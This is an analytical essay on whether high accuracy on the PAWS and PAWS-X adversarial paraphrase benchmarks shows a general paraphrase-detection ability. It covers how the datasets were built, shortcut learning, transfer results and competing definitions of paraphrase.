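# Whether high scores on adversarial paraphrase benchmarks show a general ability to detect paraphrases

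## Paraphrase detection and what a test score is taken to show

Paraphrase detection, also called paraphrase identification, is the task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. It has uses such as finding duplicate questions on a forum and catching plagiarism, and researchers also use it to test how well a language model handles meaning.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, illustrate the difficulty with three phrases:

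1. Flights from New York to Florida.
2. Flights from Florida to New York.
3. Flights to Florida from NYC.

Phrases 1 and 3 mean the same thing, while phrases 1 and 2 use exactly the same words to describe opposite journeys. A program that only counts shared words wrongly rates 1 and 2 as a perfect match and 1 and 3 as a slightly worse one.

Two sentences can also mean the same thing without sharing any words, as with "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do." This example comes from *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2026), which defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. So lexical overlap, the share of words that two sentences have in common, is a poor guide to meaning whether it is high or low.

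PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high lexical overlap. Zhang and colleagues made the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into German and back. PAWS-X, a later version, contains human translations of part of PAWS into six other languages. Both are adversarial benchmarks, which are tests whose items were built or chosen to exploit a known weakness of models.

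### Training, testing and the numbers

A paraphrase dataset is a list of sentence pairs, each labelled as a paraphrase (a positive pair) or a non-paraphrase (a negative pair). The makers usually divide the list into a training split, which a model learns from, and a test split, which they hold back for scoring.

Most of the models in this literature learn in two stages. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, first learned general patterns from a corpus of more than three billion words. Researchers then fine-tune it by adding one output layer and training the network further on labelled pairs from a single task.

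The simplest score is accuracy, the share of pairs that the model labels correctly. F1 is a little more involved. Xu, Callison-Burch and Dolan (2015), in *SemEval-2015 Task 1*, define it as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true paraphrases that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The false positive rate is the share of negative pairs that get a "yes", and the false negative rate is the share of positive pairs that get a "no". Suppose a test has 100 pairs, 44 positive and 56 negative, which is roughly the balance in PAWS-X, and a model outputs "yes" for 33 of the positives and 7 of the negatives.

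| | Right "yes" (of 44) | Wrong "yes" (of 56) | Accuracy | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 33 | 7 | 82% | 79% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Always "yes" | 44 | 56 | 44% | 61% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 56% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The bottom two rows are trivial baselines, the scores of rules that ignore the input. They show why a bare number means little. An accuracy of 56% on this test is worth nothing, and so is an F1 of 61%. (Some papers report macro F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" with the F1 for "no". On a balanced test a constant answer then gets 33%.)

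F1 does not count correct "no" answers, so it can differ widely from accuracy on a test where many pairs are not paraphrases. For example, *SqueezeBERT* (2020) gives published results of 71.2 for F1 and 89.2 for accuracy for one BERT model on one paraphrase test. Some rival papers seemed to report only F1 and others only accuracy.

*PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) uses several datasets that each contain only paraphrases or only non-paraphrases. A model's error rate is its false negative rate on the first kind and its false positive rate on the second.

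A score also depends on whether the test pairs were collected in the same way as the training pairs (in-distribution) or in a different way (out-of-distribution). In *GAPX*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT, on PAWS. The model labelled 93.6% of PAWS test pairs correctly, but only 63.6% of Quora question pairs, where random guessing would give 50%.

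Datasets with different names can still have similar distributions, though, and Zhou and colleagues measured how much they differ. They trained a model on dataset A, used it to label a sample from dataset B, trained a second model on those labels, and tested the second model on A. As a control, they did the same with a sample from A itself. The gap is how many percentage points the second model scored below the control. By their calibration, a gap above 4 makes it unlikely that A and B share a distribution. Between the Quora questions and a set of Twitter posts, the gap was 2.8 in one direction and 3.4 in the other. Between the Quora questions and PAWS, it was 43.7 and 33.2. A good result on a "different dataset" may therefore be weaker evidence of generality than it sounds.

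### Four datasets that recur

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) contains 5,801 sentence pairs from online news. Raters judged that the two sentences meant the same thing "at a high level" in 67% of the pairs (Dolan and Brockett, 2005, *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*). Candidate pairs had to share at least three words, which excluded pairs like the procrastination example.

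Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains some 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, each labeled for whether the two questions are equivalent. The non-equivalent pairs, or negatives, are mostly questions on related topics. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a widely used collection of language tests that includes both MRPC and QQP, reports that 63% of the pairs are negatives.

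PIT (Paraphrase and Semantic Similarity in Twitter) has 18,762 pairs of sentences from posts on the same trending topic. The language is informal and the wording varies a good deal. For example, "Aaaaaaaaand stephen curry is on fire" and "What a incredible performance from Stephen Curry" are labeled as paraphrases. Xu and colleagues drew the test pairs from a later period than the training pairs and excluded pairs with middling ratings from scoring.

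Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) rates sentence pairs on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 5 (the same meaning) instead of labelling them yes or no. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the guidelines, in which a bird "bathing in the sink" and a birdie "washing itself in the water basin" earn a 5, while flying out of the nest in groups and flying into the nest together earn a 2. Using STS as a paraphrase test requires choosing a cut-off on the scale.

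These benchmarks are all still in use. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for instance, uses MRPC as its test of paraphrase detection.

### Why researchers wanted adversarial tests

By 2018 models did well on QQP, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that part of this success came from a shortcut. Only about 1,000 QQP pairs consist of two questions with exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on such data can largely ignore word order and treat questions with the same words as paraphrases, because few pairs contradict that rule.

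BERT's scores confirmed the suspicion. After fine-tuning on QQP, it scored 90.5% on QQP's own test pairs but 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora sentences, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. About 31% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" would have scored nearly as well. BERT was calling almost every pair with shared words a paraphrase, including "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

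Pairs of this last kind are hard negatives, meaning non-paraphrases that look like paraphrases. An ordinary test with few of them could not have exposed the fault. To that extent the case for adversarial tests is sound, and no later work overturns it. A low score on PAWS after training on QQP revealed a real fault in those models, but it does not follow that a high score is equally informative.

### The inference from score to ability

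Papers seldom state outright that a high score shows a general ability, but the way they describe the test implies it. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) lists PAWS-X as a "multilingual paraphrase identification benchmark", and *BidirLM* (2026) describes the benchmark's aim as determining whether two sentences "convey the exact same meaning". Both descriptions name the general task, so readers will naturally take a high score as a score for that task.

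Wahle argues that if a model can handle the same meaning in many different forms, that indicates some representation of the meaning itself. This is a reason to take high scores as evidence of a general ability, but only on tests that include many different forms. Wahle also objects that a single yes-or-no decision doesn't show which linguistic changes a model can handle. The same is true of a single score totalled over thousands of such decisions.

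Written out, the inference looks something like this.

**Premise 1:** The benchmark's labels follow the notion of paraphrase that people use elsewhere.

**Premise 2:** Either the benchmark's pairs cover the ways sentences agree or differ in meaning, or success on its hard pairs implies success on the kinds of pairs it leaves out.

**Premise 3:** The model earned its score by comparing meanings, and not through shortcuts.

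**Conclusion:** The score predicts the model's accuracy on new kinds of sentence pair.

The conclusion is an empirical prediction, so anyone can check it by testing the same model on other pairs. The premises are meant to explain why the prediction should be true, and they fail in different ways.

If premise 1 fails, a model may compare meanings very well and still disagree with the labels on another dataset. For example, MRPC's raters accepted small differences in content that a stricter rater would reject.

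Premise 2 can be defended by appeal to coverage or by the claim that a model that handles hard pairs can also handle easy ones. Coverage is hard to defend for PAWS, because its pairs were selected for high lexical overlap, so the argument depends mostly on the second claim. That claim is less obviously true of models than of people, who can usually add if they can do calculus. Noticing that "New York" and "Florida" have changed places is a different skill from seeing that avoiding procrastination amounts to not postponing things. "Hard" here means hard for the models of 2018, and a pair can be hard for them without requiring every skill that other pairs require.

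In premise 3, a shortcut is a pattern in one dataset that lets a model predict the label without comparing meanings. For example, if nearly all the positive pairs in a benchmark were produced by a translation program, a model could score well by recognising the style of machine translation. A failure of premise 3 is the most serious kind, because the score then doesn't show even the narrow ability the test was designed to measure.

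Zhang and colleagues mostly claim less than the conclusion above. They say that PAWS measures how sensitive a model is to word order and sentence structure, and their experiments fit that description. They also make the broader claim that training on PAWS makes models more robust on real-world examples. Wang and colleagues were similarly cautious about a set of examples in GLUE, which they picked by hand to show particular linguistic phenomena. They warned that they did not expect results on that set to reflect overall performance. PAWS is much larger and starts from real Quora and Wikipedia sentences, but its pairs were also chosen for one phenomenon.

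### Models that trained on the benchmark and models that did not

Discussions of PAWS often fail to distinguish between two very different ways a model can get the same score. Researchers may fine-tune a model on the benchmark's training split and then test it on the test split, or they may take a model that has never seen the benchmark and ask it in a prompt whether two sentences are paraphrases.

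Michail and colleagues found the difference by accident. They were testing large language models on PAWS-X, and the models did only slightly better than chance and far worse than smaller models trained on PAWS. In their main experiment, XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, got 15.2% of PAWS-X pairs wrong after fine-tuning on the English PAWS training pairs. Llama 3 Instruct 8B, a modest open model from 2024, got 44.7% wrong when the prompt asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases". Always answering "no" would have got 44% wrong. But when the researchers tried both kinds of model on STS pairs as a sanity check, the fine-tuned models called many plainly different sentences paraphrases, while the prompted models' answers looked sensible.

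For a fine-tuned model, premise 3 is the weak point. The Wikipedia portion of PAWS has 49,401 training pairs, produced by the same process as the test pairs. A model trained on them can learn the labelling standard and any patterns the process left in the data, and can adapt to the narrow range of pairs. A high score then shows that the model learned to reproduce the labels for pairs like those in the training split, which may or may not require paraphrase detection.

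A high score is better evidence when the model never saw the benchmark, because the model cannot have learned patterns specific to it. But large language models learn from text collected across the web, which may have included the test pairs, a worry Michail and colleagues raise about benchmarks generally. Premise 1 also becomes less secure, because the wording of the prompt now helps determine what counts as a paraphrase. When they changed only the prompt, asking Llama whether the sentences were "expressing the same content", its error rate on PAWS-X fell from 44.7% to 38.1%.

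Some set-ups fall between training a model on PAWS and testing it with no examples. Michail and colleagues also put four labelled PAWS pairs into the prompt, two positive and two negative, and with the "same content" wording the error rate fell further, to 33.2%. Four examples are far fewer than the 49,401 training pairs, but they still give the model some familiarity with the test.

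## How word-swap sentence pairs are made, and what models scored on them

Zhang and colleagues made those 49,401 pairs using two methods, which affect what a model can learn from them. Swapping words inside a sentence usually changes its meaning, while translating a sentence into German and back usually preserves it.

### Swapping words

The swapping procedure starts from a real sentence on Quora or Wikipedia. With the phrase "flights from New York to Florida" it would run roughly like this:

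1. One program tags each word with its part of speech, and another looks for names of people, places and organisations. Where the second program is more than 95% confident, the type of name replaces the part of speech. The sequence of tags is a template, which in this case has two slots marked "location".
2. The words go into groups by tag, so "New York" and "Florida" end up in the same group.
3. A beam search fills the template from left to right. At each slot it tries the words still left in the matching group, and a language model scores the sentence so far. Only the 100 best partial sentences go on to the next slot. Each word goes in once, so the result has exactly the same words as the original.
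4. The best result that differs from the original becomes the candidate.

A candidate then has to read almost as naturally as the original:

LM(new) ≥ LM(original) − 3.0

LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to the sentence. If the logarithm is natural, the new sentence can be up to about 20 times less probable than the old one (e³ ≈ 20). Zhang and colleagues chose the 3.0 threshold by hand. The condition matters for premise 3 because if most swapped sentences were gibberish, a model could label the negatives correctly just by detecting bad English.

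The template swaps only words of the same kind, such as two adjectives or two people's names. For example, "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched" becomes "Tom looks over Jerry's shoulder and gets punched." Hand-written rules also removed 99% of the pairs that differed only in the order of a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A". Most of those pairs were presumably paraphrases, so removing them made a swap an even stronger sign that the meaning had changed.

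About 3% of candidates passed these steps, leaving 16,280 from Quora and 50,000 from Wikipedia. Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing the original, and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They rejected 12% of the Quora sentences and 5% of the Wikipedia ones. Most corrections were small, like changing "a apple" to "an apple".

Finally, five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, which was usually easy. A judgment took about 24 seconds, and individual raters agreed with the majority 92.0% of the time on Quora pairs and 94.7% on Wikipedia pairs. They called 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs non-paraphrases.

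For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of the five raters agreed. This excluded 12% of the Quora pairs and 8% of the Wikipedia pairs. In one excluded pair, the first question was why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swapped the centuries. Three of the five raters said the meaning had changed. Dropping such pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also leaves PAWS with few borderline cases, which a general paraphrase detector would often have to judge.

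### Back-translation and balancing

Swapping alone would have produced an unbalanced dataset, so Zhang and colleagues added back-translations of the Wikipedia sentences. They left out the Quora questions because their translation systems handled those poorly. They translated each sentence into German, kept the five best translations, and translated each of those back into English, again keeping five, for up to 25 rewordings per sentence. They chose German because translating through it reordered words more than using other languages did, and the translations were still good.

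The rewordings had to stay close to the original in vocabulary. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues turned each sentence into a list of word counts and took the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 when the counts match exactly and 0 when the sentences share no words. They required at least 0.9. One of their pairs sits right at the limit if punctuation is left out:

- Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians.
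- Erikson founded the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians.

The two sentences each have ten distinct words and share nine, so their cosine is 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9. The filter allows one changed word in a sentence of this length.

They also wanted changes in word order. If the two sentences are written one above the other, with a line joining each word to its match, the lines cross where two words have changed order. The inversion rate is the share of all pairs of lines that cross. In one example from the paper, six words have a match, which makes 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs of lines. Nine cross, so the rate is 9/15 = 0.6.

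That example is far above what the filter required. Zhang and colleagues sampled the back-translations so that at least half had an inversion rate over 0.02. A sentence with 20 matched words has 190 pairs of lines, so moving one word past four others creates enough crossings to exceed that rate. Raters judged 26,897 of these back-translated pairs and called 94.9% of them paraphrases.

The last step created new pairs by combining old ones. Call the original sentence A, its swapped version B and its back-translation C. Raters have already judged A against B and A against C. The label for B and C then follows by rule:

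- If both judgments were "paraphrase", B and C are paraphrases.
- If exactly one was "non-paraphrase", B and C are non-paraphrases.
- If both were "non-paraphrase", B and C stay out of the dataset, because two sentences that differ from a third may or may not match each other.

For example, if B is "flights from Florida to New York" and C is "flights to Florida from New York", the pair is labeled "non-paraphrase" without anyone reading it. The rules rely on sameness of meaning carrying over from pair to pair. This is safe if raters judge sameness strictly, but less so if they let small differences pass. The rules also put back-translated sentences into negative pairs, which weakens but doesn't remove the link between how a sentence was made and its label.

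| Part of PAWS | Training pairs | Development pairs | Test pairs | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP | 11,988 | 677 | none | 31.3% |
| PAWS-Wiki | 49,401 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 44.2% |
| PAWS-Wiki-Swap (extra training data) | 30,397 | none | none | 9.6% |

Some annotators had "corrected" a swapped sentence back into its source, which left pairs of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues deleted these pairs from the test data but kept them for training, where they make up about 8% of the corpus. They explain that without them, a trained model would give identical sentences a low similarity score. Nearly every pair in PAWS has high overlap, so training on PAWS alone does little to teach a model to use overlap as evidence, even when the sentences are identical.

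### What models scored in 2019

Zhang and colleagues tested six models. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, compares counts of single words and adjacent word pairs. BiLSTM processes each sentence in both directions, and ESIM adds layers to a BiLSTM. DecAtt matches words across the two sentences regardless of their order, and DIIN compares short phrases across them. BERT was the strongest general language model of the time.

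The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns of scores are for models trained on Quora data, and the last is for models trained and tested on PAWS-Wiki.

| Model | QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP and PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
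| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |
| Always "no" | about 63 | about 70 | about 70 | about 56 |

Models are scored only on the 677 development pairs of PAWS-QQP. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports that 28.2% of these pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" scores 72% and always answering "yes" scores 28%. Across the whole of PAWS-QQP, 31.3% of pairs are paraphrases, and always answering "no" would score about 69%.

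Every model trained only on QQP scored between 29% and 39% on PAWS-QQP, close to the score for always answering "yes". Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, repeated the experiment with BERT and reported its accuracy separately for paraphrases (96.9%) and non-paraphrases (9.8%). BERT therefore answered "yes" to about nine in ten non-paraphrases.

A better cut-off would hardly have helped BERT, because it ranked the pairs poorly. These models output a number between 0 and 1 and count anything above 0.5 as a "yes". Zhang and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it wouldn't be lowered if BERT's numbers were all too high. A random ranking gets an AUC roughly equal to the share of paraphrases, here about 28%, and BERT got 35.1%.

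Adding the PAWS-QQP training pairs raised BERT's accuracy to 85.0% and DIIN's to 83.8%, both well above the baseline. (Google's announcement, *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* (Zhang and Yang, 2019), gives BERT's accuracy as 83.1%, but in the paper that figure is the AUC.) BERT's accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. Adding 6,000 PAWS pairs raised the AUC of both models from about 30% to 74%, and it was still rising when all the training pairs had been used.

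The three models in between gained 23 to 34 points, but all three still scored lower than a model that always answers "no" would. Part of their gain may therefore come from answering "no" more often. Their AUC also rose to around 50%, so they had also learned something about the pairs.

On PAWS-Wiki, the bag-of-words model scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "no", as expected for a model that captures almost nothing about word order. DecAtt scored only slightly higher, at 57.1%. Its accuracy rose to 68.6% when Zhang and colleagues replaced its word representations with the output of a BiLSTM, which carries information about the surrounding words. These comparisons are good evidence for their claim about sensitivity to word order and sentence structure.

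Tools that only measure similarity still have the old weakness. In *Do LLMs Understand Context?*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard similarity measures on a PAWS-Wiki pair in which the winner and loser change places. All seven scored it high, nearly the same as a true paraphrase. This is only one pair, but some of the seven measures use neural networks newer than BERT.

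DIIN came within two points of BERT on PAWS-Wiki, although it has about 590,000 trainable parameters and BERT has over 100 million. DIIN starts from pretrained word vectors but had nothing comparable to BERT's pretraining. If such a small network can nearly match BERT, doing well on PAWS probably doesn't require broad knowledge of how people express the same thing, so high scores are weaker evidence of a general ability to detect paraphrases.

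Zhang and colleagues also trained models on 656,000 extra Wikipedia pairs that no human had labelled. They marked every swapped pair as a non-paraphrase and every back-translated pair as a paraphrase, then applied the balancing rules. Training on these pairs first and on the human-labelled pairs afterwards raised BiLSTM's score from 71.1% to 80.8%, ESIM's from 67.2% to 81.9% and BERT's from 90.4% to 91.9%. So the method that produced a pair predicts its label well enough to be useful for training, and a model might learn to recognise traces of the method as well as the meaning.

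### From Quora to Wikipedia and back

Zhang and colleagues ran one test of whether the skill transfers, training DIIN on PAWS pairs from one source and testing it on pairs from the other. The training data always included QQP, and they reported AUC rather than accuracy.

| PAWS pairs in training | AUC on PAWS-QQP | AUC on PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| PAWS-QQP | 77.8 | 70.5 |
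| PAWS-Wiki | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| PAWS-Wiki and PAWS-Wiki-Swap | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| PAWS-QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 87.0 | 93.4 |

A random ranking would score about 28 in the first column and 44 in the second. Training on Quora pairs raised the Wikipedia score from 46.0 to 70.5, while training on Wikipedia pairs raised it to 92.9, so the Quora pairs produced about half the gain that the Wikipedia pairs did. On the Quora score, training on Wikipedia pairs produced 57% of the gain from training on Quora pairs.

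The transfer is some evidence for a general ability, since a model that had only memorised facts about Quora questions would not show it. But the two sets are very similar. The same team made both, with the same swapping program and rating procedure, and about half the gain still disappeared.

Some of the loss may reflect a difference between the datasets rather than a weakness in the model. PAWS-QQP contains only swapped pairs, while PAWS-Wiki also includes back-translations. Adding the swapped-only Wikipedia pairs to the training data raised the score on PAWS-QQP from 58.5 to 70.6. Those pairs matched the test better, but they also added 30,397 training examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

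The evidence for their broader claim, about robustness on real-world examples, is weaker. The original sentences are real, but the pairs were constructed. The only ordinary dataset in the experiments is QQP, where scores stayed the same. QQP has so few pairs with identical words that an improvement on them would barely change the overall score.

The 2019 experiments show that a model can learn to handle word swaps without getting worse at the task it already knew, so anyone building a paraphrase detector can train on both QQP and PAWS. The steady QQP score doesn't show that PAWS training alone teaches a model to handle ordinary pairs, because the training data still included QQP. The RoBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on PAWS, without QQP data, did far worse on Quora pairs than on PAWS.

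### PAWS-X

Later in 2019, *PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) extended the Wikipedia part of PAWS to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Generating new swaps would have required good taggers and name recognisers for all six languages, so the team hired professional translators to translate 4,000 pairs per language from the English development set, half for development and half for testing. A machine translation service translated the training pairs.

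The translators saw each sentence on its own, so that the wording of one would not influence the other. They could skip sentences that made no sense, such as "It said that Easipower was", which removed fewer than 2% of pairs and left 23,659 human-translated pairs. Yang and colleagues reused the English labels without having anyone check them against the translated pairs.

Translation gave PAWS-X a difficulty that English PAWS doesn't have. In the Chinese version of one pair, the first sentence's translator left "Four Rivers" and "Audubon" in English, while the second's wrote both names in Chinese. A model has to recognise that these are the same names before it can compare the rest of the sentences, so PAWS-X tests a little more than word order.

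The researchers used a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages and compared several ways of training it. About 45% of the test pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" scores about 55%.

| Model and training | Average accuracy over the six languages |
|---|---|
| Bag of words, machine-translated training pairs | 52.7% |
| ESIM, machine-translated training pairs | 61.7% |
| BERT, English training pairs only | 78.6% |
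| BERT, English training pairs, with the test translated into English | 82.3% |
| BERT, machine-translated training pairs in the test language | 84.2% |
| BERT, training pairs in all seven languages | 87.2% |

The third row is the most relevant to generality, because BERT was trained on English pairs and then tested in languages for which it had seen no labelled examples. It scored 86.0% in Spanish and 85.2% in French, but only 70.5% in Japanese. The skill therefore carried over to other languages, and much better to those that resemble English, but the test still used the same kind of sentence pair.

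Yang and colleagues also compared the best model's results on the same pair across seven languages. It was right in all seven for 61.7% of the test pairs, wrong in all seven for 1.6%, and right in only some for the remaining 37% or so. A model that compared only meanings should give the same answer for every faithful translation. But some of these failures came from inconsistent translation, so the 37% figure overstates the problem.

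Of the 32 pairs that the model got wrong in every language, most were hard or ambiguous and some had a wrong label. In one mislabeled pair, Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the first sentence and Thomas Wright Hill marries "Sarah Lea" in the second, yet the label is "paraphrase". Such cases are rare, but a model that correctly answers "not a paraphrase" on this pair is marked wrong.

PAWS-X soon became easier for fine-tuned models. *XTREME-R* (2021) dropped it from a collection of multilingual tests, partly because recent progress had left less room for improvement and partly because it covers few languages. It remained harder for some prompted models. Results reprinted in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) give an average of 86.4% for a fine-tuned XLM-R Large and 73.0% for a prompted GPT-4. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) leaves open whether test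 pairs had leaked into the training data of the prompted models it covers. The PAWS family is still growing, and *KurdSTS* (2025) describes an adaptation into Central Kurdish.

### Better scores without PAWS training

Models not trained on PAWS provide better evidence for premise 3. Several groups have asked why some of those trained on QQP do better than others.

Utama and colleagues tried changing the training method. They first built a small classifier that used only the word overlap between two questions. It labelled almost 80% of the QQP training pairs correctly without using their meaning. An existing method called product-of-experts uses such a classifier to make the main model learn less from pairs that can be labelled correctly from overlap alone.

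With that method, BERT's accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS rose from 9.8% to 49.9%, but its accuracy on the paraphrases fell from 96.9% to 71.0%. It also recognised fewer of the duplicates in QQP. Total accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose a lot because most of its pairs are non-paraphrases, but much of that gain came from BERT labelling more pairs as non-paraphrases.

A simple correction is to subtract the percentage of non-paraphrases labeled "yes" from the percentage of paraphrases labeled "yes". A rule that ignores the input scores zero, whether it always outputs "yes", always outputs "no" or picks at random. Ordinary BERT scores 96.9 − 90.2 = 6.7 points, and BERT with product-of-experts scores 71.0 − 50.1 = 20.9. So product-of-experts helped BERT tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases, though less than the 40-point jump on non-paraphrases suggests.

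Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, looked at the training data instead. "Spurious correlation" is their term for a shortcut, such as the rule "same words, same meaning" in QQP. They found 247 exceptions to this rule in QQP, pairs of questions that have exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. They hypothesized that pretrained models get their ability to classify such pairs from these few exceptions.

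To test this, they needed a model that scored somewhat above the usual 36% on PAWS-QQP. They trained BERT on QQP together with several datasets for a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which raised its accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 36.1% to 45.9%. Then they removed 228 of the exceptions, fewer than one in a thousand QQP training pairs, and trained again. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random QQP pairs instead. Most of the improvement therefore depended on those 228 exceptions.

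Tu and colleagues conclude that these models make good use of rare patterns in their training data but don't extrapolate to patterns missing from it. This counts against premise 2, which requires success on one kind of pair to lead to success on other kinds. It also means that "never trained on PAWS" doesn't rule out relevant training, because a model may have seen PAWS-like pairs in other datasets. Tu and colleagues add that hand-built challenge sets often cover only one type of change, so results on them may not hold for other types.

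They also found that PAWS is hard to learn. On HANS, a test of the related task whose sentences come from a handful of templates, every model quickly reached 100% after training on about 12,000 examples. With the same number of PAWS-QQP examples, the models had trouble reaching 90%. PAWS sentences are about twice as long on average, and accuracy was lower on longer, more complex sentences. A model therefore can't get a high PAWS score by learning one trivial rule.

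Using a larger model made little difference in these experiments. BERT-large scored 40.1% on PAWS-QQP, RoBERTa-base 42.6% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. A BERT with no pretraining scored 40.6%, higher than the pretrained BERT-base at 36.1%, even though the pretrained model did far better on QQP. Total accuracy on a set like this is a poor measure of which model is better at separating paraphrases from non-paraphrases.

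Bandel and colleagues disagreed about the effect of model size. They trained RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pretrained model, on QQP for either one or six passes through the data, and scored the two kinds of PAWS-QQP pair separately. The figures below are medians of six runs, and the last column is the difference defined above.

| Model | Passes | QQP accuracy | "Yes" to paraphrases | "Yes" to non-paraphrases | Difference |
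|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 89.4 | 93.7 | 90.7 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 78.1 | 12.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 14.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 76.1 | 18.7 |
| ELECTRA-base | 1 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 6.8 |
| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 64.9 | 24.6 |
| ELECTRA-large | 1 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 76.1 | 22.3 |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 58.0 | 35.7 |

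Larger size and longer training both increase the difference in every comparison. QQP accuracy differs by only about three points between the worst and best models, so most of this change isn't visible from QQP alone. The models got better at telling word-swap pairs apart without training on PAWS, so the improvement is hard to attribute to quirks of the PAWS pairs.

Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they already handle rare material better before fine-tuning. They sorted unseen Wikipedia sentences by how probable other language models found them, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words better. Going from the base to the large version reduced perplexity on the most probable sentences by 4% for BERT and 8% for RoBERTa, but on the least probable ones by 15% and 33%. This advantage might also help a model learn more from 247 unusual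 pairs in a set of 364,000. The explanation fits Tu and colleagues' removal experiment, but it rests on a correlation across a few models, and neither team removed the 247 pairs and retrained the larger models on QQP alone.

The best model in the table still answered "yes" to 58% of the non-paraphrases. Its overall accuracy on PAWS-QQP was 56.6%, about 15 points lower than if it had always answered "no". It scored 92.5% on QQP. Bandel and colleagues did most of the research two years before publishing it, and noted that their models were already small by 2022 standards.

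## Whether different datasets mean the same thing by "paraphrase"

Every accuracy figure so far measures agreement with a dataset's labels, which depend on what the raters counted as "the same meaning." Premise 1 assumes that the PAWS raters used about the same standard as people use elsewhere.

### Definitions, from strict to loose

*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) uses one of the strictest definitions, counting two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each follows from the other. The paper calls this mutual implication, and others call it bidirectional entailment. "Treatment successful" and "The treatment was successful" qualify. A sentence about a smooth evacuation is not a paraphrase of a longer one that adds that nobody had told the passengers what was going on, because the extra fact doesn't follow from the shorter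 sentence.

What a sentence implies depends partly on what the reader already knows, though. Nighojkar and Licato used a language model to check for mutual implication, and it classified two sentences as not implying each other when they differed mainly in whether they placed Fort Lauderdale in Florida. A reader who knows where the city is learns nothing extra from the longer sentence.

Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, also require the two sentences to be exactly equivalent but not identical. They discuss the pair "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge". An earlier survey had rejected this pair as imprecise because the second sentence doesn't state that the company finished the bridge. Liu and Soh accept it because most readers would understand both sentences the same way. So people who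 agree on a strict definition can still disagree about a simple pair.

Linguists usually don't require paraphrases to have exactly the same meaning. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) relax the familiar definition, the same meaning in different wording, to include sentences whose meanings are only approximately the same. They call these quasi-paraphrases and list 25 kinds of change that produce them. Some of these changes preserve the meaning exactly, as when "Pat loves Chris" becomes "Chris is loved by Pat". But the list also includes "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube", which fail any test of mutual implication because talks can collapse. Two annotators accepted, on average, 70% of the pairs of this type as paraphrases.

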